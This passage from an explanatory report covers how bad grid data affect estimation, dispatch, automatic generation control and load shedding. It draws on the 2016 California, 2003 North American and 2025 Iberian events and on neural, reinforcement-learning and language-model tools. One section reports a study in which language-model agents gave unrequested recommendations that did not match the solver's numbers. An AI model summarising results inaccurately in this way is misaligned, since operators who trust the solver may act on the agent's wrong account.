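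Much of the benefit comes from the past data. A simple regression given the same 500 examples was nearly as accurate on voltage, and more accurate on angles in the two smaller networks. The examples also limit where the method can be used. They come from times when every meter was in service, and a sparsely measured street network may never have had such a time. After a switch operation, the model needs examples from the new layout, which a control room will not have if the layout is unexpected.

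The estimator returned a full state at every level of metering, including levels at which least squares returned nothing. Its errors were 11 to 57 times smaller than those from assuming each bus was at its historical average when all readings were available, but only 1.3 to 4 times smaller with 5% of the readings. The output was a complete set of voltages and angles in both cases, so operators could not tell from it that most of the readings were missing. A utility that installs such an estimator should keep running the conventional observability check and show operators the result.

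## What happens when automated dispatch acts on wrong data?

An error in the state estimate or the demand forecast affects power plants once the dispatch program uses it. The documented cases on real grids involve conventional software. Researchers have tested AI dispatch tools mostly in simulation, but on a real grid they would depend on the same data.

### Dispatch as an optimisation problem

FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, describes a dispatch program that covers one short period at a time and sets the output of every plant that is online. In simplified form, with one plant at each bus, the program chooses the outputs p₁ to pₙ that

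minimise c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

subject to three kinds of limit:

- **Power balance:** p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ = D
- **Plant limits:** pᵢ(min) ≤ pᵢ ≤ pᵢ(max) for every plant i
- **Line limits:** −Fₗ ≤ Hₗ₁(p₁ − d₁) + … + Hₗₙ(pₙ − dₙ) ≤ Fₗ for every line l

Here cᵢ is the cost of a megawatt-hour from plant i, dᵢ is the demand at its bus, D is total demand and Fₗ is the most that line l can safely carry. Hₗᵢ is the share of plant i's output that flows over line l, which the program calculates from the topology. The full version repeats the line limits for the failure of each single line or generator.

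The dispatch program checks line limits with a simplified calculation called DC power flow, because the full equations take longer to solve. DC power flow omits voltage, so even with perfect data, a dispatch can meet every limit in the program and still leave voltage too low somewhere.

A solver can prove that its answer is the cheapest one within the limits, but the proof applies only to the values of D, F and H that the program received.

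### A dispatch that is safe only in the model

Suppose a city uses 200 MW. A remote plant can supply up to 150 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour, and a local plant can supply the rest at €60. Two identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, connect the remote plant to the city. In the program's model, both lines are in service and each carries half of the remote plant's output, but one is actually out of service for any of the reasons in the previous section.

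| | In the model | On the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in service | 2 | 1 |
| Flow on each line in service | 75 MW | 150 MW |
| Share of the line's limit | 75% | 150% |
| Cheapest safe dispatch | 150 MW remote, 50 MW local | 100 MW remote, 100 MW local |
| Cost per hour of that dispatch | €6,000 | €8,000 |

The program sends 150 MW, and the remaining line carries 150% of its limit. Optimisation makes this kind of error more harmful because the program uses as much cheap capacity as it can. The opposite error, a working line that appears to be open, would cost the city only €2,000 an hour.

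The example leaves out the limits that protect against single failures. With them, the program would send at most 100 MW over the two lines together, so that either line could carry everything if the other failed. The only line actually in service would then carry exactly 100 MW. It would not be overloaded, but the false switch position would have used up the margin for the next failure without operators knowing. If the line tripped, the city would lose 100 MW of supply.

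Errors in total supply are easier to correct than errors in line flows, because automatic generation control starts to make up a shortfall within seconds and nothing comparable corrects an overloaded line. But automatic generation control has data problems too.

### Automatic generation control with a bad input

In a large interconnected grid, each system operator has to balance its own area. Its software measures the imbalance with the area control error (ACE):

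ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

The frequency bias, B, is a negative number, in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, that reflects how strongly the area should respond to a change in frequency. Suppose an area should export 500 MW but exports only 300 MW, the frequency is 59.98 hertz instead of 60, and B is −100. The export shortfall contributes −200 MW to the area control error (ACE) and the low frequency contributes −20 MW, so the ACE is −220 MW and the software signals power plants to produce 220 MW more. If the meter on a line that exports 150 MW fails and the software records zero, the ACE becomes −370 MW and the software requests 150 MW too much.

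According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, Nevada Power lost telemetry from a transmission line, which made its area control error (ACE) calculation wrong. An operator turned off automatic generation control, which stayed off for 57 minutes, but did not adjust the plants by hand. Turning off the software stopped the bad orders, but without manual adjustments nobody was balancing the area. The regional reliability body judged the risk to be moderate.

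In a case that NERC published in September 2023, a company's automatic generation control sent invalid targets to its power plants after a quarterly update to its grid model. The area control error (ACE) then moved outside its expected range. NERC traces the problem to an error in converting the model from one format to another.

*Abnormal Area Control Error due to a Model Translation Error* (Hatch, 2023) describes how the model passed through software from one vendor, a conversion tool the company had built itself, and an energy management system from a second vendor. Some of the resulting targets were zero megawatts. Zero is a valid target for a plant that should stop, so a check that only rejects impossible values would not catch the error.

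Staff went back to the previous model while they looked for the cause. Operators warned their neighbours, disconnected pumps to reduce demand, and called many power plants at once to tell them to raise output. Hatch recommends that companies compare every field of a new model with the old one, including fields that have never caused trouble, and test the new model with every program that will use it.

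A backup control centre does not help if it runs the same faulty software as the primary centre. NERC's *Loss of AGC During Routine Update* (2020) describes a software update that led to the loss of automatic generation control. NERC advises companies to run a change at one centre long enough to find any harm before installing it at the other.

### The California case

A more serious case occurred on 9 November 2016. NERC published it in April 2017 as *Dispatched Reduction in Generation Output Causes Frequency Deviation*, without naming the company. The minutes in Northwest Power Pool's *Operating Committee* (2017) identify it as the California ISO, the system operator for most of California. The table combines these minutes with the California ISO's own account, *November 9, 2016 Frequency Event* (Traweek, 2017).

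| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | A routine data transfer corrupts an input to the market software, which schedules and dispatches plants |
| 11:15 | The next run fails, and the software falls back on plans from the last good run, which end at 13:00 |
| 12:23 | A faulty run orders 313 start-ups, as well as shutdowns, for the hour after 13:00 |
| 12:39 | Staff finish correcting the data |
| 13:33 | The software orders plants to cut about 2,500 MW |
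| 13:42 | An emergency dispatch orders plants to add 1,540 MW |
| 13:45 | The area is more than 3,200 MW short, and frequency falls to 59.834 hertz |
| 13:53 | The area is back within its limits |

The old plans did not cover the hour after 13:00, and the software treated the missing results as a decision to switch plants off. This is the same mistake as replacing a lost wind reading with zero, except that here the zero became an order to power plants.

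Operators spotted the bad instructions early. They blocked many of them, sent warnings and asked the companies that ran the plants to call before starting or stopping anything. They could not block the 13:33 orders in time, so they phoned the companies and told them to ignore the orders. But many plants follow the dispatch signal automatically, and output fell by about 1,900 MW in 11 minutes, according to WIRAB's *Role of the Reliability Coordinator and Balancing Authorities in the Western Interconnection* (2017).

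The reliability coordinator ordered the California ISO to shed 1,000 MW of load, then withdrew the order at 13:52 as frequency recovered. No customers lost power. Neighbouring areas helped by producing almost 1,600 MW more than scheduled. Without that help, a small isolated grid with the same software fault might have had a blackout.

The largest cut came 54 minutes after staff had corrected the data. Correcting an input does not cancel the schedules the software has already built from it, so staff also need a way to find and withdraw them.

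Traweek lists several weaknesses in the safeguards. The automatic block on unusual instructions did not cover start-ups and shutdowns. The "abort" button worked fully only if operators pressed it before a countdown ended. In one attempt, it stopped the broadcast to the plants, but the instruction still went to the market software, so the software's record of the plants' orders was presumably wrong too. The California ISO decided to limit the number of start-ups and shutdowns in one run and to make the software reuse its last good solution when data are faulty.

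The 2016 and 2023 cases both started with a routine transfer of data between programs. Neither involved AI, but an AI dispatch tool would need such transfers too.

### Neural networks that imitate the solver

A neural network can learn to approximate the dispatch problem. Engineers solve it for thousands of patterns of demand and train the network to reproduce the answers. The trained network gives a dispatch in a fraction of a second, which is useful when the full power flow equations are slow to solve or when staff want to compare many scenarios. Training typically minimises

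(distance from the solver's answer)² + λ × (amount by which the dispatch breaks the limits)

A larger λ makes violations rarer but does not rule them out, because the cheapest dispatch often lies exactly on a limit. In the example, the correct dispatch with one line loads that line to its limit of 100 MW. A neural network that is typically off by 2 MW, equally often in either direction, would overload the line about half the time.

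Testing on random cases can miss the worst violations. Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, searched for them systematically. Each unit in their neural networks outputs either zero or its input, whichever is larger. Once the units that output zero are known, the calculation is linear, so an optimisation program can search through the combinations for the input that causes the largest violation. This is a form of formal verification because it gives a proven upper limit on the size of violations, rather than results from a sample of cases.

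On simulated grids of up to 300 buses, the proven worst case was up to about ten times as bad as the worst case found by sampling. The largest violations occurred at the edges of the range of demand in the training data. Training the network on a wider range of demand than it would encounter in use reduced these violations.

Another remedy is to repair the neural network's answer before anyone uses it. In *DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021), the network sets only some of the outputs, and the power balance equations determine the others. The method then adjusts the result in small steps until it also meets the remaining limits. If the network assigns 103 MW to the remote plant in the example, the balance equation sets the local plant to 97 MW, and the adjustment moves both to 100 MW. In simulated tests, DC3 met the limits at close to the lowest possible cost.

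Topology errors can come from the neural network or from the control room's records. A neural network trained only with both lines in service, and without switch positions as an input, will keep recommending 150 MW even after operators know that one line is open. A repair step with the correct topology would correct this. But if the control room's records wrongly show both lines in service, the repair step applies their combined limit of 200 MW and leaves the 150 MW unchanged.

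### Reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning suits problems in which one action affects the next, such as switching lines over a day. In 2019, the French transmission system operator, RTE, started a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Agents operated a simulated grid in five-minute steps by switching lines, changing their connections inside substations and adjusting the output of power plants. An overloaded line disconnected if the agent did not reduce its load in time, and a blackout ended the run.

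*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports that more than 300 people took part in the 2020 contest. One version included an opponent that disconnected lines. The leading agents combined learning with conventional calculation. They typically did nothing while all lines were well below their limits, and otherwise simulated a shortlist of actions before choosing one.

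These contests were a serious test of changes in topology, but the simulator's standard observation gives agents complete data with no measurement errors. Success in the contests therefore does not show how an agent would handle a line that has opened while its data still show it closed. Simulating actions first would not help, because the simulation would also treat the line as closed.

The 2021 contest made agents more useful as advisers by requiring them to warn a simulated operator when they were likely to fail. Each warning used up some of the operator's limited attention. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark built on RTE's simulator, adds standard tasks and explicit safety limits. The paper tests widely used learning algorithms and concludes that real grids would need new methods.

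A frozen meter reading is especially dangerous when an agent acts on it repeatedly. Suppose an agent moves 10 MW away from a line whenever its flow is above 90 MW, and the meter has frozen at 95 MW. The reading doesn't change when the agent acts, so the agent moves another 10 MW every five minutes. After half an hour it has moved 60 MW needlessly and may have overloaded another line. A conventional control loop would do the same, but engineers usually limit how far it can go. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, warn more generally that an agent's errors can accumulate from one step to the next and that some of its actions may be irreversible.

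A common protection is a safety layer, a separate program that checks each action before it takes effect. If the action would break a limit, the layer blocks it or replaces it with the nearest permitted one. For a dispatch p̂, it solves

minimise (p₁ − p̂₁)² + … + (pₙ − p̂ₙ)², subject to the same plant, balance and line limits as before

The layer can correct a badly trained agent, and engineers can test the layer without understanding the agent's neural network. But the layer needs a model of the grid to calculate power flows. Researchers also propose using such agents for emergency load shedding, where a wrong action directly disconnects customers.

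### Language-model agents that call grid software

A language-model agent is a chatbot-style model that can run other programs. In grid work, it turns a plain-language request into commands for a power flow solver, reads the results and selects what to run next. The solver calculates the power flows, so the agent does not have to estimate them.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems* (Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles, 2026) found five such tools for grids in June 2026. Their developers had tested them mostly on small grids. The test cases for one tool had unlimited transmission capacity, so no dispatch could overload a line. Another study in the survey found that a large grid does not fit into a language model's working memory, and that the model often kept the healthy parts of the grid and dropped the parts that needed attention. An agent can therefore work from incomplete data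 even when the control room's data are complete.

The researchers built their own agent from the features that these tools share and gave it six planning tasks of increasing difficulty. They ran each task ten times, on grids of 100 to 100,000 buses, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. None of the tasks involved live dispatch.

| Task | OpenAI model | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|
| Find every bus that can take a new 100 MW load | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
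| Check voltage support from a new generator at every bus | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Four harder tasks, such as testing line and generator failures | No valid result | No valid result |

The success counts for the first two tasks were the same on the 100-bus and 1,000-bus grids. In its five failed attempts, the DeepSeek agent left out the reactive part of the new load, which affects voltage. It detected the omission and requested a corrected calculation. But the software that stored earlier results ignored reactive load when comparing requests, so it treated the new request as a repeat and returned the old, wrong results. The solver had worked correctly, but this stale-data fault inside the AI tool kept the corrected request from reaching it.

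The agents also made recommendations that the researchers had not asked for, such as which solution was cheapest. These recommendations did not match the solver's numbers for either model at any grid size. An operator who knew that a trusted solver had done the calculation might not check the agent's summary of it.

In the simplest task on grid failures, the OpenAI agent spent its effort working out what counted as a failure and never sent one to the solver. Newer models may well do better at this, but a better model would not have fixed the stored results, and the agent's own failures on the two largest grids came mainly from the surrounding code. After that code was improved, the agent could respond to the first two tasks on the 10,000-bus grid. A utility should therefore test the whole tool, including its storage and data links, and do so again after each update.

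### What the safeguards guarantee when the input is false

Most of the safeguards rely on a model of the grid. The table applies each safeguard to the example in which one of two lines is open but the data show both as closed.

| Safeguard | What it guarantees | Result for the 150 MW dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Repair step | The final dispatch meets the limits in the model | Accepted, because the modelled limit is 200 MW |
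| Safety layer | No action takes effect if the model predicts a violation | Accepted, because the model predicts 75 MW on each line |
| Formal verification | No input within a stated range causes a violation above a stated size | The proof is valid, but for a grid with two lines |
| Robust dispatch | The limits hold for every grid condition on a list | Reduced to 100 MW if the list includes the open line |

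Formal verification can cover some measurement errors if engineers include them in the proof's assumptions. For instance, they could prove that no line exceeds its limit by more than 3 MW as long as every reading is within 5 MW of the true value. The proof would cover ordinary meter noise, but not a frozen meter that reads 40 MW below the real flow.

Robust dispatch means choosing the cheapest plan that stays safe under every condition on a list. In the example, it would cost €2,000 an hour more than the ordinary dispatch. Treating every line on a large grid as possibly open all the time would be too expensive, so it makes more sense to do this only for lines with contradictory data, such as a switch that appears closed beside a meter that reads zero. Robust dispatch does not protect against errors that are missing from the list.

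### Should conventional solvers enforce the limits?

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) argues that "greater autonomy demands more structure". Actions on a grid must satisfy fixed limits every time, including in rare conditions that the training data hardly cover, but a generative model produces output that resembles those data. Instructions in a prompt and penalties in training make violations less likely but cannot enforce a limit. The paper therefore proposes using conventional optimisation to set the boundaries within which AI acts. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested on a grid in the paper.

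The argument is convincing for errors that the AI itself makes. A solver with correct data would catch a neural network's dispatch that puts 103 MW on a line with a 100 MW limit. It would also catch a language model's unsafe recommendation, as long as the final orders go through the solver and don't rely on the model's summary. The check takes little computation, because testing whether one dispatch meets the limits is much easier than finding the best one.

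The division of work protects much less against false data. California's dispatch software in 2016 was a conventional optimisation program with explicit limits, and it still ordered a cut of about 2,500 MW that the grid could not spare. In the two-line example, the solver approves the overload. Adding a solver to an AI tool can create false confidence if both use the same state estimate, because their agreement is not evidence that the estimate is right.

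In addition to a solver, Dai and colleagues ask for tests against the worst plausible conditions, monitoring that can detect trouble, a way to recover from it, and a named person or team to be responsible when a warning appears. On grids with poor data, these safeguards matter more than the choice between a solver and a neural network.

Some checks do not depend on the grid model. A program can compare new orders with the previous ones and hold back any set that changes total output by more than, for example, 1,000 MW within 15 minutes. That rule would have stopped California's 2,500 MW cut. It would also have stopped the 1,540 MW increase that operators needed nine minutes later, so operators must be able to override such a limit quickly.

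## How can these errors lead to a blackout or unsafe load shedding?

A wrong forecast or dispatch order rarely cuts off customers by itself, because reserve and safety margins absorb most errors. Customers lose power when an error uses up those margins. This can take hours, as supply falls behind demand until operators have to disconnect some customers. It can also take minutes or seconds, when one piece of equipment disconnects automatically to prevent damage and the strain shifts to other equipment.

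### A shortage that builds over hours

Suppose a system operator forecasts evening demand of 10,000 MW, schedules enough power to meet it and holds 700 MW of reserve. Demand turns out 350 MW higher than forecast. Missing data have also made the wind forecast 480 MW too high, as in the earlier example of twenty wind farms. The shortfall is then

demand error + wind error − reserve = 350 + 480 − 700 = 130 MW

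If operators notice the shortfall in the early afternoon, they can start another plant, buy power from a neighbour or pay factories to use less. If they notice it at 6 p.m., a plant that needs four hours to start won't be ready in time, and they have to disconnect just over 1% of demand, usually by cutting off districts in turn, each for a short time.

In practice operators would disconnect more, because they need to keep some reserve for the next equipment failure. If they hold back 500 MW, they have to shed 630 MW. Using the whole reserve to cover forecast errors would keep more customers connected for the moment, but the failure of one large plant could then lower the frequency enough for automatic relays to disconnect people without warning.

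Underestimating supply can cause needless load shedding. If a server fails and the software replaces the readings of a working wind fleet with zeros, the forecast shows a shortage that does not exist. In California in 2016, bad dispatch orders nearly caused such cuts.

### An overload that spreads within minutes

Three identical lines, each with a 100 MW limit, carry 240 MW into a city. The table shows what happens if one fails and nobody acts.

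| | Flow on each remaining line | Load to shed in the city |
|---|---|---|
| All three lines in service | 80 MW | None |
| One line trips | 120 MW | 40 MW |
| A second line overheats and trips | 240 MW | 140 MW |
| The last line trips | – | The city has lost all 240 MW |

A correct contingency analysis would show the danger while all three lines still work. The dispatch program could then move 40 MW of production to plants inside the city, and nobody would lose power. If the state estimate does not show the problem, operators get no warning until the first line trips. If a second line trips, the amount of load they must shed more than triples.

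The grid's frequency stays normal until the last line trips because supply still equals demand, so it provides no warning and doesn't trigger the relays that respond to frequency changes.

### North America, 14 August 2003

In 2003, a cascade of this kind cut power to about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid in northern Ohio, and MISO, its reliability coordinator, lost track of the grid's condition that afternoon. Both used conventional software.

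| Time | MISO | FirstEnergy |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | The state estimator's error is too large, because its model includes a line that is out of service | |
| 13:07 | An analyst has corrected the model but forgets to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on | |
| 13:31 | | A 597 MW generating unit on Lake Erie trips |
| 14:02 | A line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips, but stays in service in the estimator's model | |
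| 14:14 | | The alarm software stalls |
| 14:40 | Staff turn the automatic runs back on, but the estimator finds no solution | |
| 14:41–14:54 | | The main server fails, then its backup |
| 15:05 | | A 345-kilovolt line trips, and operators do not notice |
| 15:08 | | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again when staff run it by hand | |
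| 16:04 | Both programs run automatically again | |
| 16:06 | | A heavily overloaded line trips, and the failure spreads beyond Ohio |

The line that tripped at 14:02 had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area. It contributed to the blackout only because MISO's model still showed it in service. When an engineer suspected that the line was the problem, an operator wrongly replied that it was in service, and another 20 minutes passed before a call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, confirmed that it was out. A learned estimator would probably have given MISO an estimate of the grid's state at 14:40, but that estimate would have been based on a network model that still included the tripped line.

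Unlike MISO's staff, who knew that their estimator had failed, FirstEnergy's operators did not know for over an hour that anything was wrong with their computers. SCADA still collected correct measurements and sent them to neighbouring control rooms. But operators cannot watch thousands of values at once, so they relied on alarms, and they took the silence to mean that nothing had changed. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed. The computer staff knew that the servers had failed but did not tell the control room. When neighbours telephoned with news of line trips, the operators discounted it based on their outdated information.

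Demand forecasts were too low from 11 to 14 August, but a power shortage did not start the blackout. Just before 15:05, the grid could still have survived any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of the line that was about to trip. Once that line tripped, the grid could no longer survive some further failures. FirstEnergy had about an hour to act but did not reduce load, and the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the company had not demonstrated an effective programme for manually shedding load when voltages fell. Meanwhile, two more 345-kilovolt lines tripped after touching trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and their load moved onto smaller lines, which began to fail at 15:39.

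### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The 2025 blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal spread through high voltage instead of overloaded lines. It was the first of its kind and the most severe on the European grid in over 20 years, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) estimate that 167 more people than normal died in Spain over the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no increase in Portugal.

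Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid in every AC cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it has the opposite effect. Transmission lines produce reactive power when they carry little power, so voltage tends to rise as the power flowing through them falls.

Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Suppose a plant produces 200 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output falls to 100 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, which raises the voltage. The lines also carry less power, which raises the voltage further. If the voltage gets high enough for a neighbouring plant to disconnect, that plant stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises again.

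In the half hour before the blackout, the grid twice began to oscillate, with power swinging back and forth between regions. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. These steps also raised the voltage. The table, compiled from Bialek's *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026), shows what followed.

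| Time | Event | Supply lost or demand added |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants trip | 208 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Local networks draw more power, partly because rooftop panels trip | 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz trip | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip | 928 MW |

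These losses total 2,535 MW in 78 seconds. Large wind and solar plants had also cut their output by about 500 MW. According to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026), the panel's coordinator told journalists that the grid was beyond saving at 12:33:18. The alternating-current lines to France disconnected three seconds later, and the last link disconnected three seconds after that.

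ENTSO-E names several causes rather than one. Some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have. Staff had to connect reactors by hand, and only about 58% of reactor capacity was connected when the voltage began to climb. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while other European countries stop at 420. Some plants were required to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, so there was little or no margin between normal operation and disconnection.

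Many plants had protection settings that did not match the rules, and some disconnected too early. Bialek notes that transmission voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, although plants had been tripping for more than 20 seconds by then. This is also a data problem, because a contingency analysis that assumed every plant followed the rules would have predicted that the plants that disconnected early would stay connected, even if every voltage reading was correct.

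### What nobody could see or later reconstruct

Neither the system operators nor the local network companies could monitor or control most rooftop solar systems, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The investigators had to infer what these systems did using data from two manufacturers of inverters, which convert the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current. The data showed panels tripping as the transmission voltage rose. The investigators could therefore only partly explain the 317 MW rise in net demand. Some of it came from lost rooftop generation and some from appliances that draw more power at higher voltage.

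Larger plants also left gaps in the record. According to the final report, as quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’*, plant owners had no recordings of some early trips, so the panel could not establish why those units disconnected. The report also says that clocks were not always synchronised well enough to put events in order, and that its list may omit some trips. The panel never found the cause of most of the trips in the last second before the collapse, which removed 928 MW. Digital Substation adds that there were too few high-speed sensors to reconstruct the earlier oscillations fully.

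The known causes are enough to explain how high voltage caused the blackout, but the missing records concern the first minute, when it could still have been prevented. The gaps also limit what a machine-learning warning system could learn from the event, because the data include no reliable label for why many of the plants tripped.

Poor data also slowed the recovery. To restart a dead grid, operators create small islands around plants that can start without outside power, then reconnect customers in blocks small enough for those plants to supply. If rooftop panels on the same lines also start producing, the block's net demand changes without operators seeing it, and the island may collapse. Power Magazine reports that several attempts to build islands failed, including in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore power to those regions from neighbouring ones. Voice links to local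 network companies and power plants also failed. Portugal's grid was back after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16.

### Automatic and manual load shedding

Load shedding is meant to stop a failure before it becomes a blackout. Automatic load shedding uses relays in substations. An under-frequency relay measures the local frequency and disconnects its feeder when the frequency falls below a set level. Relays are set to different levels, so a deeper fall disconnects more customers. Other relays disconnect feeders when local voltage is low. All of these relays can work without telemetry, a state estimate or a working control room.

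They have to be automatic because frequency can fall so fast. Before power plants respond, the rate is roughly

rate of fall = shortage × normal frequency / (2 × energy stored in spinning rotors)

If an isolated 50-hertz grid with 50,000 megawatt-seconds of stored energy suddenly loses 1,000 MW of supply, its frequency falls by 1,000 × 50 / (2 × 50,000) = 0.5 hertz per second. It reaches 49 hertz in two seconds, before a person could react.

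In manual load shedding, operators decide how much demand to disconnect and divide it among the local network companies, which switch off feeders. This is too slow for a sudden loss of supply, but it suits an evening shortage or an overloaded line that can tolerate the extra heat for some minutes. Operators can also choose where to disconnect demand, which matters because overloads are local. In the three-line example, disconnecting 40 MW inside the city protects the two remaining lines, but disconnecting 40 MW next to the remote power plant does not. But manual shedding depends on the same telemetry and state estimate as dispatch, and FirstEnergy's operators could not have ordered it for an overload they did not know about.

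The automatic relays in Spain and Portugal worked as designed in 2025, but they were designed for a shortage of supply. By the time the frequency fell, high voltage had already disconnected too many plants. The relays raised the voltage further by disconnecting customers' equipment that absorbed reactive power and leaving the lines more lightly loaded. Bialek reports that, according to the later investigation, blocking the relays would not have saved the grid.

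### How load shedding goes wrong

Load shedding can provide too little relief because many plans date from a time when every feeder only consumed power. Suppose a relay scheme disconnects three feeders, each with 20 MW of load, and engineers count on 60 MW of relief. Rooftop solar has since spread on two of them. Disconnecting a feeder also shuts down its solar panels, so the relief is the load minus the solar output.

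| Feeder | Load | Rooftop solar | Relief from disconnecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 MW | 0 MW | 20 MW |
| B | 20 MW | 15 MW | 5 MW |
| C | 20 MW | 25 MW | −5 MW |
| All three | 60 MW | 40 MW | 20 MW |

Feeder C was sending 5 MW to the rest of the grid, so disconnecting it deepens the shortage by that amount and leaves its customers without power. Europe's expert panel recommends "reverse-power blocking", which keeps a relay from disconnecting a feeder that is exporting. In this example, it would raise the total relief from 20 to 25 MW, still far below the planned 60 MW. The scheme would need more feeders at noon than at night, so someone has to know how many it needs at a given time.

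The panel therefore also asks for live data on flows and small generators down to each feeder. Spain did not have this information in 2025. Two months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish system operator, confirmed that load shedding on its transmission grid had worked correctly but lacked the information to assess shedding on the local networks. A model that estimates rooftop solar output could supply some of the missing data. But if it estimated feeder C's output at 15 MW when the true figure was 25 MW, operators would expect 5 MW of relief from disconnecting the feeder and get none. A single meter where the feeder leaves the substation measures the net flow directly, so a utility should install that first.

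Relays can disconnect too much load. If the isolated grid above is short of only 400 MW and its relays disconnect 1,000 MW, it has a surplus of 600 MW. Frequency then rises by 0.3 hertz per second until power plants reduce their output. Some plants disconnect when frequency is too high, which can create a new shortage.

**Shedding load too late** increases the amount that must be shed. In the three-line example, 40 MW is enough after the first trip, but 140 MW is needed after the second. Delay also makes the decision harder for operators, who must disconnect more people based on a quickly changing picture of the grid.

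Load shedding can cut off the wrong customers. Utilities usually try to spare feeders that serve hospitals and other essential users, but the list can be incomplete or out of date. Small sites may be more exposed than large ones. *When the lights went out* (Goiana-da-Silva, Madureira-Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) reports that Portuguese hospitals ran on generators during the blackout, while several smaller health facilities had none. Staff in the north of the country moved vaccines and medicines to a supermarket's refrigerators. Phone networks also failed, and without them people can't report that a cut has hit the wrong place.

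### Controllers that learn when to shed load

Fixed relays cannot adjust to the day's solar output or choose the feeders that would best relieve a particular line. Researchers have therefore trained reinforcement learning agents to shed load on simulated grids. The agent receives voltages, frequency and flows at short intervals, and decides which feeders to disconnect. Its training typically minimises a penalty such as

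a × (amount by which voltages and frequency break their limits) + b × (MW disconnected)

The engineer's choice of a and b determines how much load the agent will shed to avoid a violation. If b is too large, the agent waits too long to shed load, and if b is too small, it disconnects people who could have kept their power.

Delayed measurements can make a well-trained agent disconnect too much load. Suppose the grid is short of 1,000 MW, and the agent sheds 500 MW every half second for as long as its readings show the frequency falling. With fresh readings, it stops after two steps, when supply and demand balance. If the readings are one second old, it takes two more steps before they show that the fall has stopped. It has then shed 2,000 MW, and the grid has a surplus of 1,000 MW. Training on instant data doesn't teach the agent to wait for the effects of its earlier orders. Including realistic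 delays in training would help, as would giving the agent a record of its recent orders so that it can account for load it has already disconnected.

Missing measurements tend to cause the opposite error. If the software replaces a lost voltage reading with its historical average, the agent receives a normal value from a part of the grid where voltage may be collapsing, and does nothing. Tests with complete and immediate data cannot reveal either fault. Until developers have tested an agent with missing and delayed data, a sensible use for it would be to choose, some minutes ahead, which feeders the local relays should disconnect if frequency falls. The relays would still measure frequency themselves, so if the data link failed, they could still protect the grid using a slightly outdated choice of feeders.

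### Has an AI system caused a blackout?

No official inquiry is known to have attributed a blackout to an AI system. The inquiry into the 2003 blackout blamed conventional software, poor training, untrimmed trees and weak coordination. ENTSO-E's analysis of the Iberian blackout does not list an AI failure among the causes.

*Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents the Iberian blackout as an AI failure. Xiao, Wu and colleagues write that the grid used AI extensively and that AI systems for forecasting and stability "failed to provide early warning during the disturbance". They do not name any of these systems or the companies that ran them, or cite a record of what the systems did.

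The sources that Xiao and colleagues cite do not fill this gap. One of the three works they cite for the blackout, by Goiana-da-Silva and colleagues, is about the Portuguese health service. Another, S&P Global's *Lessons from the Iberian blackout* (2025), appeared a week after the event, when the cause was still unknown, and does not report that any AI system failed. For the blackout's lesson about automated control, Xiao and colleagues cite a paper from 2022, three years before the blackout.

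They also describe the trigger as a loss of 15,000 MW within five seconds, an early figure that S&P Global attributes to Spain's prime minister. In the official sequence, the grid lost about 2,500 MW over 78 seconds before the point of no return, so a loss of 15,000 MW can only have been part of the collapse that followed.

The part of the argument about incomplete measurements holds, since the official investigation found that operators could not see most small generators. But an AI warning system would have had no data from most rooftop panels and could not have predicted that some plants would disconnect too early. Even a correct warning at 12:32 would have left operators little more than a minute to connect reactors by hand.

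The lack of an official finding is less reassuring about the future than about the past. Most AI on real grids still forecasts or advises, so its errors reach customers through a schedule or a person's decision, and an inquiry may record only that schedule or decision. In Iberia, investigators could not obtain fault recordings from some ordinary power plants. If a forecasting model contributes to a blackout, investigators will also need its inputs and output, which most American utilities could not reconstruct, according to the expert Wilden interviewed.

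## Can human operators catch a wrong recommendation in time?

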